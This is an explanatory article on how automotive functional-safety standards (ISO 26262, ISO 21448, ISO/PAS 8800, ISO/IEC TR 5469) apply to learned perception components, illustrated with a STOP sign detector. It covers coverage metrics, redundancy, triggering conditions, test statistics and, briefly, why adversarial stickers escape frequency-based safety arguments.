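Software doesn't wear out, so a failure rate per hour makes little sense for it. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* notes that basic redundancy cannot prevent systematic failures, since both copies would behave in the same faulty way. Part 6 instead specifies a process for developing software. According to the preview of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, this process runs from safety requirements through architecture and unit design to unit verification, integration and tests of the embedded software.

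For each step, the standard lists methods in tables and marks each one as highly recommended, recommended or neither, depending on the ASIL. In the 2011 edition, for example, running independent copies of a function in parallel to handle errors was recommended at ASIL C and highly recommended at ASIL D.

Structural coverage is among the stricter methods. It measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Take a line from the braking software:

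if stop_sign and distance < 90 and not stopped: brake

Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement, which here takes one test in which the car brakes. Branch coverage also requires a test in which it doesn't. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests that show each of the three conditions changing the outcome by itself, which takes four tests. By common accounts, the standard highly recommends statement coverage for ASIL A and B, branch coverage for B to D, and MC/DC for D.

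The program that runs a trained network is short. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results and, in many designs, replaces negative sums with zero. One photograph runs every line of this code and, because some sums are positive and others negative, exercises both outcomes of the comparison with zero. That comparison has only one condition, so MC/DC requires no further tests. A single picture of a STOP sign can therefore produce complete coverage by all three measures even if the network labels it "speed limit 80". Structural coverage measures only code, and what the network has learned is stored as data, in its weights.

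Tracing also fails, because the left side of the V requires a complete specification of each component's behaviour and a training set can't supply one. Salay and colleagues make this point, drawing on earlier work by Spanfelner and others. They doubt that anyone could write a full specification for recognising a pedestrian, because people learn such categories partly from examples.

Road authorities specify the shape, colours and lettering of a physical STOP sign, but the network receives images of it. Some are taken at an angle, through rain or with a branch in front, and no rule determines which of them still show a STOP sign. Salay and colleagues suggest writing partial specifications where possible, such as that a pedestrian is less than 9 feet tall. A similar rule could reject a detected "STOP sign" ten metres wide, but it could not recover a sign that the detector missed, because there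 would be no detection to apply the rule to.

Code review is poorly suited to neural networks. In ordinary code, a reviewer can look at "distance < 90", ask where the 90 comes from and check the calculation. Reading ResNet50's 25.6 million weights at one per second would take 296 days without a break, and the reviewer would learn very little, because a weight means nothing apart from the others. Salay and colleagues add that retraining on the same data can produce quite different weights, so the next version would need a new review.

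### The 2017 critique

Salay and colleagues examined the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 before ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 existed. They found problems in five areas: the definition of hazards, the kinds of fault, the use of training sets, end-to-end networks and the required software techniques.

Part 6 contained 75 techniques, of which 34 applied to individual software units. The researchers sorted these 34 by whether they would work on a learned component. About 40% did not apply at all, such as the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose, which has no counterpart in a trained network. Others needed adapting, including the walk-through, in which a programmer takes colleagues through the code. Many of those that carried over unchanged test only the component's inputs and outputs. Fault injection also carried over, since engineers can break connections in a network or change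 weights at random and observe the effects. Most of the highly recommended techniques that still applied were for the lower ASILs, which cover lower risks.

The 40% figure counts every technique equally, so a naming rule weighs as much as fault injection. It is more useful as evidence that Part 6 was written with ordinary programming languages in mind than as a measure of how much safety is missing.

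They recommended that the standard describe techniques by purpose ("accepted clarity increasing" techniques, for instance) and relax the demand for a complete specification where perception is involved. They also advised against end-to-end networks, which some developers have since adopted. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted each requirement in Part 6 to supervised learning and proposed new ones for the gaps. (Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800 now contains a similar gap analysis.) But the second edition of ISO 26262, published in December 2018, doesn't list machine learning among its main changes, which include motorcycles, semiconductors and model-based development. Pavlitska and colleagues confirm that the standard doesn't explicitly mention neural networks.

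Salay and colleagues do, however, count defects in the training set, the learning algorithm or the network's layout as faults, and hold that the existing failure analysis can handle them. This is convincing for an ordinary bug, such as a script that swaps the labels of two signs. It is less clear for a training set with too few faded signs. Calling that shortage a fault would bring the missed STOP sign back within ISO 26262, while Ward's scheme would leave it to ISO 21448 as a danger of intended behaviour. The choice may not matter much in practice, since it doesn't help engineers find out what the training set lacks.

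### ASIL decomposition

Developing a component to ASIL D is expensive, and the usual methods may not work for a learned component. ASIL decomposition can partly address this problem. Engineers may divide a requirement between two redundant elements, which can lower the grade required of each, if each can meet the safety goal alone and the two are sufficiently independent. By common accounts, ASIL D can split into B and B, C and A, or D and QM.

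For perception, the D and QM split would let the network stay at QM and apply the strict requirements to a simple checker. This can work when the checker has an output to judge, such as a steering command that is too sharp for the car's speed. But when the network misses a STOP sign, there is no output to judge. The checker then needs a separate source of sign locations, perhaps a map, and that map must meet the ASIL D requirement.

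With a B and B split, two recognisers look for the sign and the car stops if either finds it. Salay and colleagues recommended a similar arrangement, using different models and training sets so that disagreement would reveal a possible error. If each recogniser misses one sign in 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same sign once in a million. But the signs that are hard for one are often hard for the other. If the second recogniser misses a tenth of the signs the first misses, both fail once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Stopping when either one reports a sign also means more stops for signs that aren't there.

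Engineers can check the circuit diagram for a shared power supply or chip. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which the vehicle verifies at runtime that its redundant subsystems are independent and diverse. A blind spot common to two training sets is much harder to find and would not appear on any diagram, but it could invalidate the decomposition.

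### The hardware and software around the network

A good reply to this is that ISO 26262 still governs the computer that runs the network. Salay and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose connection changes at random. The cause is a conventional fault in the underlying software or hardware and has little to do with neurons.

Memory is the clearest case. The weights of ResNet50 take up about 819 million bits when stored as 32-bit numbers. A single flipped bit can turn a weight of 0.02 into roughly 7 × 10³⁶, which may outweigh everything else in its layer. Error-correcting memory repairs a single flipped bit, and the standard's hardware metrics give manufacturers a reason to pay for it. The standard's hardware requirements also cover programmable chips, which some manufacturers use to run neural networks.

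The software on either side of the network is ordinary code, so reviewers can read it and coverage has its usual meaning. Part 6 has an annex on software configuration, and a manufacturer that treats the weights as configuration data can at least verify that the car has loaded the right file, undamaged. Ward also lists freedom from interference as a key property of an architecture, which means, for example, that a fault in the entertainment system can't delay the braking software on the same computer.

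This covers a large share of what can go wrong in a car, and a learned detector running on unreliable hardware would do more harm than good. But a computer that works correctly will also carry out a bad network's calculations without error. Ward complains that people use the term ASIL too readily and without context. A supplier's claim that a chip is suitable for ASIL D concerns faults in the chip and is not evidence that the network running on it can read signs.

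### The third edition

The standard is under revision. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2026), on hardware, is now a draft international standard. Its 12-week ballot starts on 14 October 2026 and would end in early January 2027. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2026), the guidelines, has the same ballot date. According to ISO (2026), such a draft needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote, and a final draft then goes to another vote.

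In January 2024, Ward expected publication at the end of 2027. Omnex, a training company, gives the second quarter of 2028 in its *Automotive Standards Update* (2026). That date may be too late, because Omnex also put the start of the draft ballot in late 2027, about a year later than the date ISO now lists.

It isn't yet clear how extensively the new edition will cover machine learning. UL, a safety certification company, predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the committee would tailor Part 6 to machine learning and add guidelines for training data. In July 2026, Omnex still listed the validation of machine learning, including training data and drift in a network's behaviour, among the gaps for the committees to address. The published scopes for the drafts of Parts 5 and 10 don't mention machine learning and still exclude nominal performance. New requirements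 would most naturally go in Part 6, whose 2018 edition remains current after a review in 2024. *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists a revision that began in October 2024.

In March 2026 ISO also registered a proposal for a separate document, 8800-2, which would set general requirements for AI safety in road vehicles and leave the details of machine learning to later parts of the series. If ISO follows this plan, most of the new requirements for learned components will probably appear in that series, and ISO 26262 will continue to deal mainly with faults.

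## Safety when nothing is broken: ISO 21448 and the conditions that defeat perception

ISO 21448 covers cases where a car does what its designers intended and is still unsafe, which ISO 26262 assumes do not occur. The subject of ISO 21448 is the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from "functional insufficiencies".

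The free preview of ISO 21448 gives examples of what can go wrong in a car without faults. The system may fail to perceive its surroundings correctly, cope badly with variations in sensor input, or make decisions that people don't expect. According to the preview, these factors are particularly relevant to machine learning. The 2019 predecessor was meant mainly for driver assistance at driving automation levels 1 and 2, while the 2022 standard covers levels 1 to 5.

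The preview also bears on whether a training set with too few faded signs counts as a fault. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but says they need their own measures, which complement those in ISO 26262. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which presents a method for analysing errors in driving systems that use AI, similarly argues that ISO 26262 does not cover the insufficiencies of AI components well enough, whereas ISO 21448 explicitly includes them.

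### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

A functional insufficiency can be a performance insufficiency, such as a camera with too short a range, or an insufficiency of specification, meaning that the description of what the car should do is incomplete or wrong. ISO's example of an insufficiency of specification is an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process because nobody included it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies the distinction to a system that plans a car's path, counting limited steering capability as a performance insufficiency and an incomplete rule about following distance as an insufficiency of specification.

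Incomplete requirements and technical limits call for different remedies. More training images may help a detector that fails on half-covered octagons, but they won't help much if nobody has decided what the car should do at an unusual sign. The two problems are hard to separate in learned components, because the training images serve as much of the specification. If the images include no STOP signs behind branches, the resulting misses could be classed as either. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) places both generally beyond the scope of ISO 26262, so the classification shouldn't decide which standard applies.

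An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The insufficiency is the algorithm's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that made it misread that sign. Conditions can also build up gradually. For example, a branch may grow across a sign over the summer, and low autumn sun may then make the rest of the sign hard to see.

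Other parts of the system may still prevent the hazard. If the camera is the car's only source of information about STOP signs, ISO calls the camera's blind spot a single-point functional insufficiency. If the car also has a map of the signs, it will drive through the junction without stopping only when the camera and the map both fail. ISO 26262 treats hardware faults similarly, but here neither the camera nor the map has to break.

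### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, based on whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. The examples here apply these areas to STOP signs.

| | The car behaves safely | The car behaves hazardously |
|---|---|---|
| **Known scenario** | Area 1: a clean sign in daylight | Area 2: a sign behind a branch, which tests have shown that the detector misses |
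| **Unknown scenario** | Area 4: an odd situation that nobody has considered but the detector handles | Area 3: an odd situation that nobody has considered and the detector gets wrong |

The aim is to shrink Areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers can shrink Area 2 by improving the car or restricting where it drives. Area 3 is harder to shrink because nobody can list what it contains. In the standard's 2019 predecessor, ISO sets the goal of minimising it "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort", which leaves considerable room for judgement.

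Researchers have tried to make the search more systematic. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) starts from a long list of potential triggering conditions but concludes that the real world contains infinitely many, too many to cover by hand. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, point out that the standard lists factors to consider but gives no concrete method for finding new ones. Their method combines a Bayesian network, which links conditions through probabilities, with statistical hypothesis tests. Experts examine the scenes that the method picks out and suggest what might have caused trouble. The researchers then add those conditions to the network and test it again. The method still depends on the experts recognising the cause.

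### A STOP sign behind a branch

The preview of the 2022 standard gives the order of the activities. Most of the detail in this example follows the 2019 text, and the distances are invented.

The engineers begin by describing what the car does, which sensors it has and what limitations they already know about. They then identify hazards, here that the car enters a junction without stopping. At this point they consider the consequences but not the cause. Unlike ISO 26262, the procedure assigns no ASIL. The engineers judge whether the behaviour could credibly lead to harm, as missing a STOP sign in a driverless car clearly could, and if so they look for triggering conditions.

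The search starts from both the components and the environment. Someone who knows that the detector's scores fall when part of an octagon is missing may ask what could hide part of a sign, which leads to the branch. Someone else may note that trees grow beside country roads and ask how they affect the detector, which leads to the branch as well.

So far the branch is only a potential triggering condition. To find out whether it is an actual one, engineers can compare the system's performance with and without it, as the validation tool suite does. Suppose the detector finds an unobstructed sign from 120 metres away, but finds it from only 50 metres when a third of its face is hidden, and misses it entirely when more than half is hidden. The car needs about 82 metres to stop from 80 km/h, so a branch that hides a third of the sign would leave it too little distance to stop before the sign.

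The team can now modify the system by retraining the detector with images of partly hidden signs, moving the camera, or adding a map that stores the positions of STOP signs. It can also restrict the function. At 60 km/h the car would need only 46 metres, so a lower speed on roads with dense hedges would be enough for the sign that is one-third hidden. It would not help with the sign that is more than half hidden, and the team might have to exclude some roads altogether. The standard also includes handing control to a driver, but this car has no driver. After each change, the team updates the specification and repeats part of the analysis, since retraining can make the detector worse at something else.

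Verification covers known hazardous scenarios (Area 2). Engineers might hang branches in front of a sign on a test track, vary the amount of cover and the light, and repeat the tests in simulation. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that the 2019 text lists aspects of perception to test but leaves open how to test them.

Validation is the search for unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3) through long drives, fleet tests and randomised inputs. For example, a test car might miss a stop sign with no branch in front of it because a nearby tree casts a lattice of shadows across it. The engineers would then add the shadows to Area 2 and repeat the process.

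When the results are good enough, a review recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. The 2022 edition added a clause on the operation phase, which includes monitoring incidents in the field. This is particularly important for vegetation, because a sign that was clear during tests in March may be half hidden by June, even though the car has not changed.

### Acceptance criteria and the arithmetic of rare events

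To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, a manufacturer sets an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres. It also sets a validation target, the test result that would support a claim to have met the criterion. ISO's example is an endurance run of a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) describes the standard as requiring quantitative criteria for each safety goal, which engineers can divide among subsystems such as perception, but the definition in the preview also allows qualitative criteria.

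The preview leaves the numbers blank ("one accident per X km"). Manufacturers can derive them from accident statistics or from the record of similar systems. The 2019 text also mentions the French principle GAMAB, under which a new system should be at least as good overall as existing ones. A car could therefore handle one hazard somewhat worse if it handled others sufficiently better. Another option is to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, weighing each further reduction against its cost.

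Demonstrating a low rate takes a lot of driving. Suppose hazardous events happen independently of one another at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is

P(no events) = e^(−λT)

To find the highest rate that is still compatible with an event-free test at 95% confidence, set this probability to 0.05 and solve for λ:

λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

So a manufacturer that wants to claim fewer than 10⁻⁸ events per hour needs about 3 × 10⁸ hours of driving without an event. This is roughly 34,000 years, or 34 years for a thousand cars driving nonstop. If one event occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours.

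The figure of 10⁻⁸ comes from the hardware target for ASIL D, and ISO 21448 doesn't impose it on perception. The required testing can also be shorter because most missed STOP signs don't cause a crash. If one missed stop in 100 causes a collision with crossing traffic, a limit of 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour allows 10⁻⁶ missed stops per hour. Testing for that rate takes 3 × 10⁶ hours, which a thousand cars driving continuously could complete in 125 days. The 2019 text permits this kind of adjustment and gives the example of unintended braking, which causes a rear-end crash only if another vehicle is following.

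The formula is simple, but its conditions are hard to meet. The test drives have to resemble customers' driving. The software has to stay the same, because a retrained detector may behave differently enough that the hours driven with its predecessor no longer count in full. Someone also has to notice the events. A missed sign sets off no alarm, so the engineers need a separate record of where the signs are.

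A low average risk can also hide a serious problem for particular people. According to the 2019 text, a very low probability of excessive braking across a fleet can still be unacceptable if one structure always triggers it. The car is dangerous for someone who passes that structure on the way to work, however low the fleet average is. The same is true for a commuter whose route includes the one STOP sign that the detector always misses.

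### What simulation can replace

Simulation is most useful once engineers know what to look for. A simulator can place the same branch in front of the same sign ten thousand times, at different angles and in different light. It can include crossing traffic without putting anyone in danger. It also holds the true position of every sign, so the software can count each miss.

The largest reductions in testing come from sampling difficult scenarios more often than they occur on the road. Suppose one STOP sign in 500 has a third or more of its face hidden. If the detector finds all of 3,000 simulated signs of this kind, its miss rate on them is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Such misses would then affect fewer than one in 500,000 STOP signs. Showing the same by ordinary driving would require passing about 1.5 million STOP signs.

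The figure of one in 500 in this calculation has to come from a survey of real roads, because the simulator can't provide it. The calculation also assumes that simulated branches affect the detector as real ones do, which engineers can check only by photographing real branches. A realistic-looking picture is not sufficient evidence of this, because networks sometimes respond to details of an image that people would not notice. The 2019 text calls for a rationale for why a simulated error represents the real phenomenon.

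Simulation is much weaker as a way of exploring Area 3. It can reveal unexpected combinations of ingredients that somebody programmed into it, such as branch, rain and low sun. It is unlikely to reveal the lattice of shadows if its trees cast only soft, blurred shadows. Road driving remains necessary for finding the ingredients, even though there will never be enough of it to prove a rate of 10⁻⁸ directly. (The 2021 draft of ISO 21448 had annex sections on sampling scenarios and on reducing validation testing, so the committee was well aware of the problem.)

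### Misuse, abuse and the vandalised sign

ISO 21448 does not cover "cybersecurity threats" or "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which ISO calls feature abuse. The 2021 draft gives the example of a driver who attaches a substitute hand to the wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands. The other exclusions are faults covered by ISO 26262, hazards directly caused by the technology itself (such as eye damage from a lidar beam), and electric shock, fire and similar hazards unless the intended functionality directly causes them.

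ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. Direct misuse may itself trigger hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, a driver activates a highway function in a town, and the car fails to react to a STOP sign. Misuse is indirect if it only makes the outcome worse, as when the driver of a level 2 car falls asleep and can't correct the system's mistakes.

Indirect misuse usually needs several failures at once: the road camera misses the sign, the driver is inattentive, and the camera that monitors the driver does not detect this. These failures may be related, as with redundant sign recognisers. Low sun ahead can blind the road camera and also lead the driver to put on sunglasses, which hide the eyes from the monitoring camera.

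A vandalised sign doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The vandal isn't using the car, so "misuse" and "feature abuse" both describe the act poorly. But the preview includes "passive infrastructure" in the scope of ISO 21448, as part of the vehicle's surroundings, and a road sign is an obvious example. On that reading, the analysis should cover a sign under graffiti as well as the sign behind a branch.

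Stickers designed to fool a detector are harder to classify. The 2021 draft excluded "attacks exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities". The published scope instead excludes "cybersecurity threats", an apparently broader phrase, but a table in the introduction keeps the older wording and assigns such attacks to ISO/SAE 21434. The stickers could plausibly be a cybersecurity threat, and therefore outside ISO 21448, but they exploit a vehicle security vulnerability only if a blind spot in a detector counts as one.

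Field data rarely show why the stickers are there, so it is probably sensible to treat every such case as a triggering condition and also pass it to the security team.

The 2019 text already includes an example of unintended deception. Some places have used an optical-illusion drawing of a child running into the road to alert drivers, and the drawing can also fool a car's vision system. As countermeasures, ISO suggests radar or an analysis of how the image moves as the car approaches. Both would work equally well if a prankster had painted the child. The same text lists "altered image patches" among the randomised inputs for testing cameras. But random patches are a weak test of resistance to attack, because an attacker can search for the most damaging pattern and a random generator will rarely produce it.

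### Why ordinary frequencies do not bound an attack

In the predecessor's worked example of emergency braking, radar echoes from manhole covers, tunnels and drinks cans could make the car brake for no reason. The engineers limit the strength or duration of braking and then test the known scenarios. They resolve all except a moving drinks can, which they accept because a can will very rarely move in front of a car.

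This is reasonable for cans that roll into the road by accident. But anyone who knows about the weakness can roll one in on purpose, and the rarity of such accidents then provides no protection.

The same problem applies to signs. In simplified form, the rate of missed STOP signs is a sum over conditions c:

rate = Σ (how often c occurs) × (probability of a miss, given c)

A condition that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to the overall probability of a miss, even if the detector misses every sign the condition affects. Engineers can therefore leave it unaddressed and still meet their target. But an attacker looks for a condition that makes a miss likely and then causes it. The estimate of how often the condition occurs came from drives on which nobody was trying to cause it, so it doesn't account for attacks.

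Suppose a fleet drives a million hours a day and has a limit of 10⁻⁶ missed stops per hour, which allows one missed stop a day. If someone puts up a sticker that makes every car miss the stop at a junction that 200 of them pass daily, that junction alone causes 200 missed stops a day. The attacker can also choose a busy junction, where far more than one missed stop in 100 would end in a collision. The 3/T bound fails here however many hours the manufacturer has driven, because it holds only if the future rate equals the rate during the test.

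A manufacturer with good incident data could roughly estimate how often attacks occur overall, much as insurers price burglary and car theft from records of deliberate acts. But insurers have long records and can change their prices every year. Attacks on sign recognition would be harder to predict, since one person can publish a working pattern and many others can print it the same afternoon. Attackers, unlike branches in front of a sign, also respond to defences. If the manufacturer retrains the detector to resist one sticker, they can look for another.

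This mainly undermines the statistical part of the argument, and much of the rest of the loop still works against an attacker. Engineers can ask what would happen if the detector missed a particular sign, and add a map or reduce the speed, without knowing how often that will happen. The 2019 text lists worst-case analysis among its methods, and this doesn't require an estimate of frequency either. But a manufacturer can't accept a known weakness because it is rare in ordinary traffic and then claim that the car is also safe from people who exploit it.

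### Graffiti and damage belong in the analysis

Not every altered sign is a security matter. Most people who paint on signs, put stickers on them or shoot holes in them are presumably not thinking about neural networks. The damage they do is fairly steady, and a road agency or a carmaker can count it. If a survey of 10,000 STOP signs found 150 with graffiti, the manufacturer could use the 1.5% frequency in its risk calculation and the photographs for training and tests.

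But a national average may not be enough, because graffiti is concentrated in certain districts and a robotaxi working in one will encounter far more of it than the average car. The survey has to cover the operating domain, and someone needs to repeat it because the kinds of stickers people use change over time.

Making a detector robust to ordinary damage may also make it harder to attack, since a detector trained to recognise partly covered signs relies less on any single patch of the image. But a low miss rate on random graffiti does not set an upper limit on the miss rate for a pattern that an attacker has optimised, and a manufacturer should not present it as one.

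### The annex on machine learning and the next edition

Annex D.2 of ISO 21448 is titled "Implications for Machine Learning", according to *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023). The annex is informative, meaning it sets no requirements, and the free previews show little more than its heading. The 2019 text had an annex of about two pages on off-line training, and the corresponding section took up about six of the 2021 draft's more than 170 pages. Fuller guidance followed in a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024).

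On 14 October 2025 ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision. The revision reached the working-draft stage, which is early in the process, on 3 July 2026, and the 2022 edition remains in force. The ISO entry for the new draft repeats the current scope word for word, including the exclusion of cybersecurity threats, although the committee could still change the scope.

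## Standards written for learned components: ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/IEC TR 5469 and UL 4600

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both apply to a car with a learned detector, but neither gives much detail on how to specify, train or test one. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 to fill that gap. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives more general guidance for all industries, and UL 4600 covers the safety case for a whole autonomous product. None of the three sets a maximum failure rate for a learned component, so manufacturers have to choose a figure and justify it.

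### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

According to the introduction in its free preview, ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 for the risks of malfunctioning AI and extends ISO 21448 for the risks of functional insufficiencies. It applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It concentrates on machine learning but doesn't detail particular methods, such as deep neural networks.

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI that doesn't monitor the road, such as an engine controller that optimises its own performance. ISO 21448 doesn't apply to such systems. In a case study, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a system that estimates the charge left in a battery, and omits ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors. All three standards apply to a sign recogniser because it depends on a camera.

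ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. The engineers responsible for the whole vehicle carry it out under the older standards and pass the resulting safety requirements to the team that builds the AI system.

ISO also proposes a causal model that runs from a root cause through an error in the AI system to a hazard. The preview shows only the model's headings, but the faded STOP sign illustrates it. The root cause might be a training set with too few faded signs. The error is the missing box in the detector's output, and the hazard arises when the car fails to brake. A flipped bit in the network's weights could cause the same error. Engineers need to know the root cause, because more pictures of faded signs won't help against flipped bits. ISO also classifies errors by their effect on safety. Some are harmless, such as a single missed frame that the tracker can bridge.

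*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800 as iterative. The cycle starts with the safety case and the safety requirements, then continues with the data and the model. The team revises the requirements using, among other inputs, insufficiencies found in customers' cars.

### A STOP sign from vehicle goal to test result

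*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a free worked example from BSI, takes a STOP sign detector through one pass of the life cycle. Hawkins researches safety cases at the University of York and belongs to the BSI committee that mirrors ISO's work on vehicle electronics. The numbers are only illustrative, but readers can use them to check whether each step supports the one before.

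| Step | What Hawkins specifies |
|---|---|
| Vehicle goal | A permitted number of missed STOP signs per 1,000 miles (the example leaves the number open) |
| Detection | Correct detection in 95% of frames when a STOP sign on the car's path is within 80 metres |
| Position | An error of no more than 1.2 metres |
| Model performance | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 |
| Model robustness | The same score across set levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage |
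| Data | Images of every viable combination of those levels, among other requirements |
| Test result | A score of at least 0.90 up to level 0.5 on a haze scale |

The vehicle goal is measured in missed signs, but the detection requirement is measured in frames. A car travelling at 80 km/h covers the last 80 metres in 3.6 seconds, or 108 frames at 30 frames per second. A detector could meet the 95% requirement by missing about five frames of every sign, which would hardly matter, or by missing one sign in 20 completely and detecting the rest in every frame. Hawkins notes that the system's architect can specify how many detected frames the car needs for each sign, and the team would need such a rule to connect the detection requirement to the vehicle goal.

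The distance also depends on the car. The car in the earlier example needs 82 metres to stop from 80 km/h, so it would have to detect the sign from a little further away.

Hawkins also limits false detections, because a car that stops for no reason may cause a rear-end collision. The requirement is ambiguously worded, but it presumably means that at least 99% of frames without a STOP sign should produce no false detection. At 30 frames per second, this would allow 18 false detections a minute, and the later stages would have to remove nearly all of them.

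The model requirement then combines all of this in the average precision score, which measures how precise the detections remain as the detector finds more of the real signs. A detector that finds 90% of the signs without any false alarms, and never finds the other 10%, scores 0.90. It passes the model requirement but misses twice as many frames as the detection requirement allows. Hawkins does say the team must justify its threshold against all the safety requirements. Since the score can't exceed the share of signs the detector finds, the team would need a threshold of at least 0.95 to rule out this case.

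### Requirements on the data

A team can trace a requirement to images, though not to particular weights in a network. According to Hawkins's summary, ISO/PAS 8800 requires a defined life cycle for each dataset, from gathering the data to maintaining it. The team must analyse how gaps in the data could violate a safety requirement, specify countermeasures, and link its dataset requirements to the safety requirements on the AI system. These rules apply to training images some of the discipline that ISO 26262 applies to written specifications.

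The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. Because the car is for the United Kingdom, the team removes images of signs that don't apply there. It merges several rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards some of the many speed-limit images to balance the data. Labelers must draw each box around the whole sign, even if a branch hides part of it, and other people check a random sample.

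It is hard to cover every viable combination of conditions with 52,000 images. The listed levels give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. An even distribution would give about 30 images per combination, fewer than one for each type of sign. Some combinations can't occur, but real images are also unlikely to be evenly distributed, and most will probably show undamaged signs in decent weather.

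Hawkins's team finds too few images with heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones. It uses simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, and it checks random samples of the AI's output. The earlier caution about simulated branches also applies to this synthetic rain.

### Testing the model

ISO/PAS 8800 requires pass/fail criteria for every test case, as well as tests of both the individual AI components and the integrated system. Some of its methods for designing test cases, such as testing at boundary values, come from ISO 26262. For the STOP sign, this could mean testing at exactly 50% obscuration, the highest level in the example.

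People who didn't develop the model assemble the test images. They add combinations that are difficult for human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. In the haze test, the selected model keeps its score of 0.90 up to level 0.5. If "high" fog corresponds to a level above 0.5, the model meets its robustness requirement for only part of the input space. The team must then report the limit to the vehicle engineers, who could restrict the car to lighter fog.

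Hawkins also wants to show that the detector spots STOP signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The haze test can't show this without a comparable measurement of drivers.

### The safety case and monitoring in use

Under ISO/PAS 8800, the team collects its evidence in the AI system's safety case, which ISO calls an assurance argument. The specification includes an example argument and a section on the role of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning. Hawkins builds the argument in five fragments as the work proceeds, so the team can find problems such as a gap in the data before training begins.

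The argument also has to remain valid after the car goes on sale. ISO/PAS 8800 has a chapter on operation that covers collecting field data, evaluating the risk the data reveal and re-examining the argument periodically. If the manufacturer retrains the model, the model is validated and approved again before deployment. A manufacturer could find missed signs by comparing the detected signs with a map or with reports from later cars on the same road.

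Hawkins's example ends before this phase. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) similarly criticises AMLAS, an established method for building safety cases for machine learning, for dealing mainly with assurance during development.

### Annex C, robustness and the 2024 draft

Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800 is an informative, seven-page analysis of where ISO 26262 needs changes for machine learning. ISO sells the text, but its draft of August 2024 shows the annex's structure. A short section adapts Part 4, on system-level development, and a much longer one adapts Part 6, on software. Another annex covers how to identify software units within a neural network. Part 6 prescribes tests for individual units, but a network has no obvious ones.

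The contents pages include no heading on adversarial inputs or attacks. The draft's annex on design and development measures has headings on robust learning and on data unlike the training set, and both could apply to altered signs. For further guidance on safety-related properties, ISO refers to other documents, including ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 on the robustness of neural networks. ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't appear in the table that relates ISO/PAS 8800 to other publications. The committee didn't make attacks a main topic, though the paid text may discuss them under another heading.

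In Hawkins's example, robustness means the score stays high across listed levels of weather, light, obscuration and damage. Graffiti and ordinary stickers count as obscuration or damage. As with ISO 21448, passing tests of ordinary damage doesn't show resistance to a pattern an attacker has optimised.

The draft is a reasonable guide to the structure of the final text, but not to its exact wording. Member bodies voted on it from 21 August to 16 October 2024, and ISO moved it to publication the next day. The main headings stayed the same. In the draft's introduction, the committee proposed to adapt Parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262, whereas the published introduction refers to the whole series. The title of the annex with the example safety case now refers to "an AI system" instead of "an AI-based vehicle function".

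### Usage levels and technology classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, gives guidance on AI in safety functions. The complete main text is available in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical national edition. The report sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect safety, and AI technologies by how well existing safety standards can deal with them. The examples in this table apply the usage levels to road signs.

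| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | A recogniser that makes the car brake for STOP signs |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network that diagnoses a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that labels training images for the STOP sign recogniser |
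| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't | A tool that labels images for the lens diagnosis |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A sign-based speed recommendation that makes emergency braking less frequent |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A recogniser for tourist signs on a separate computer |

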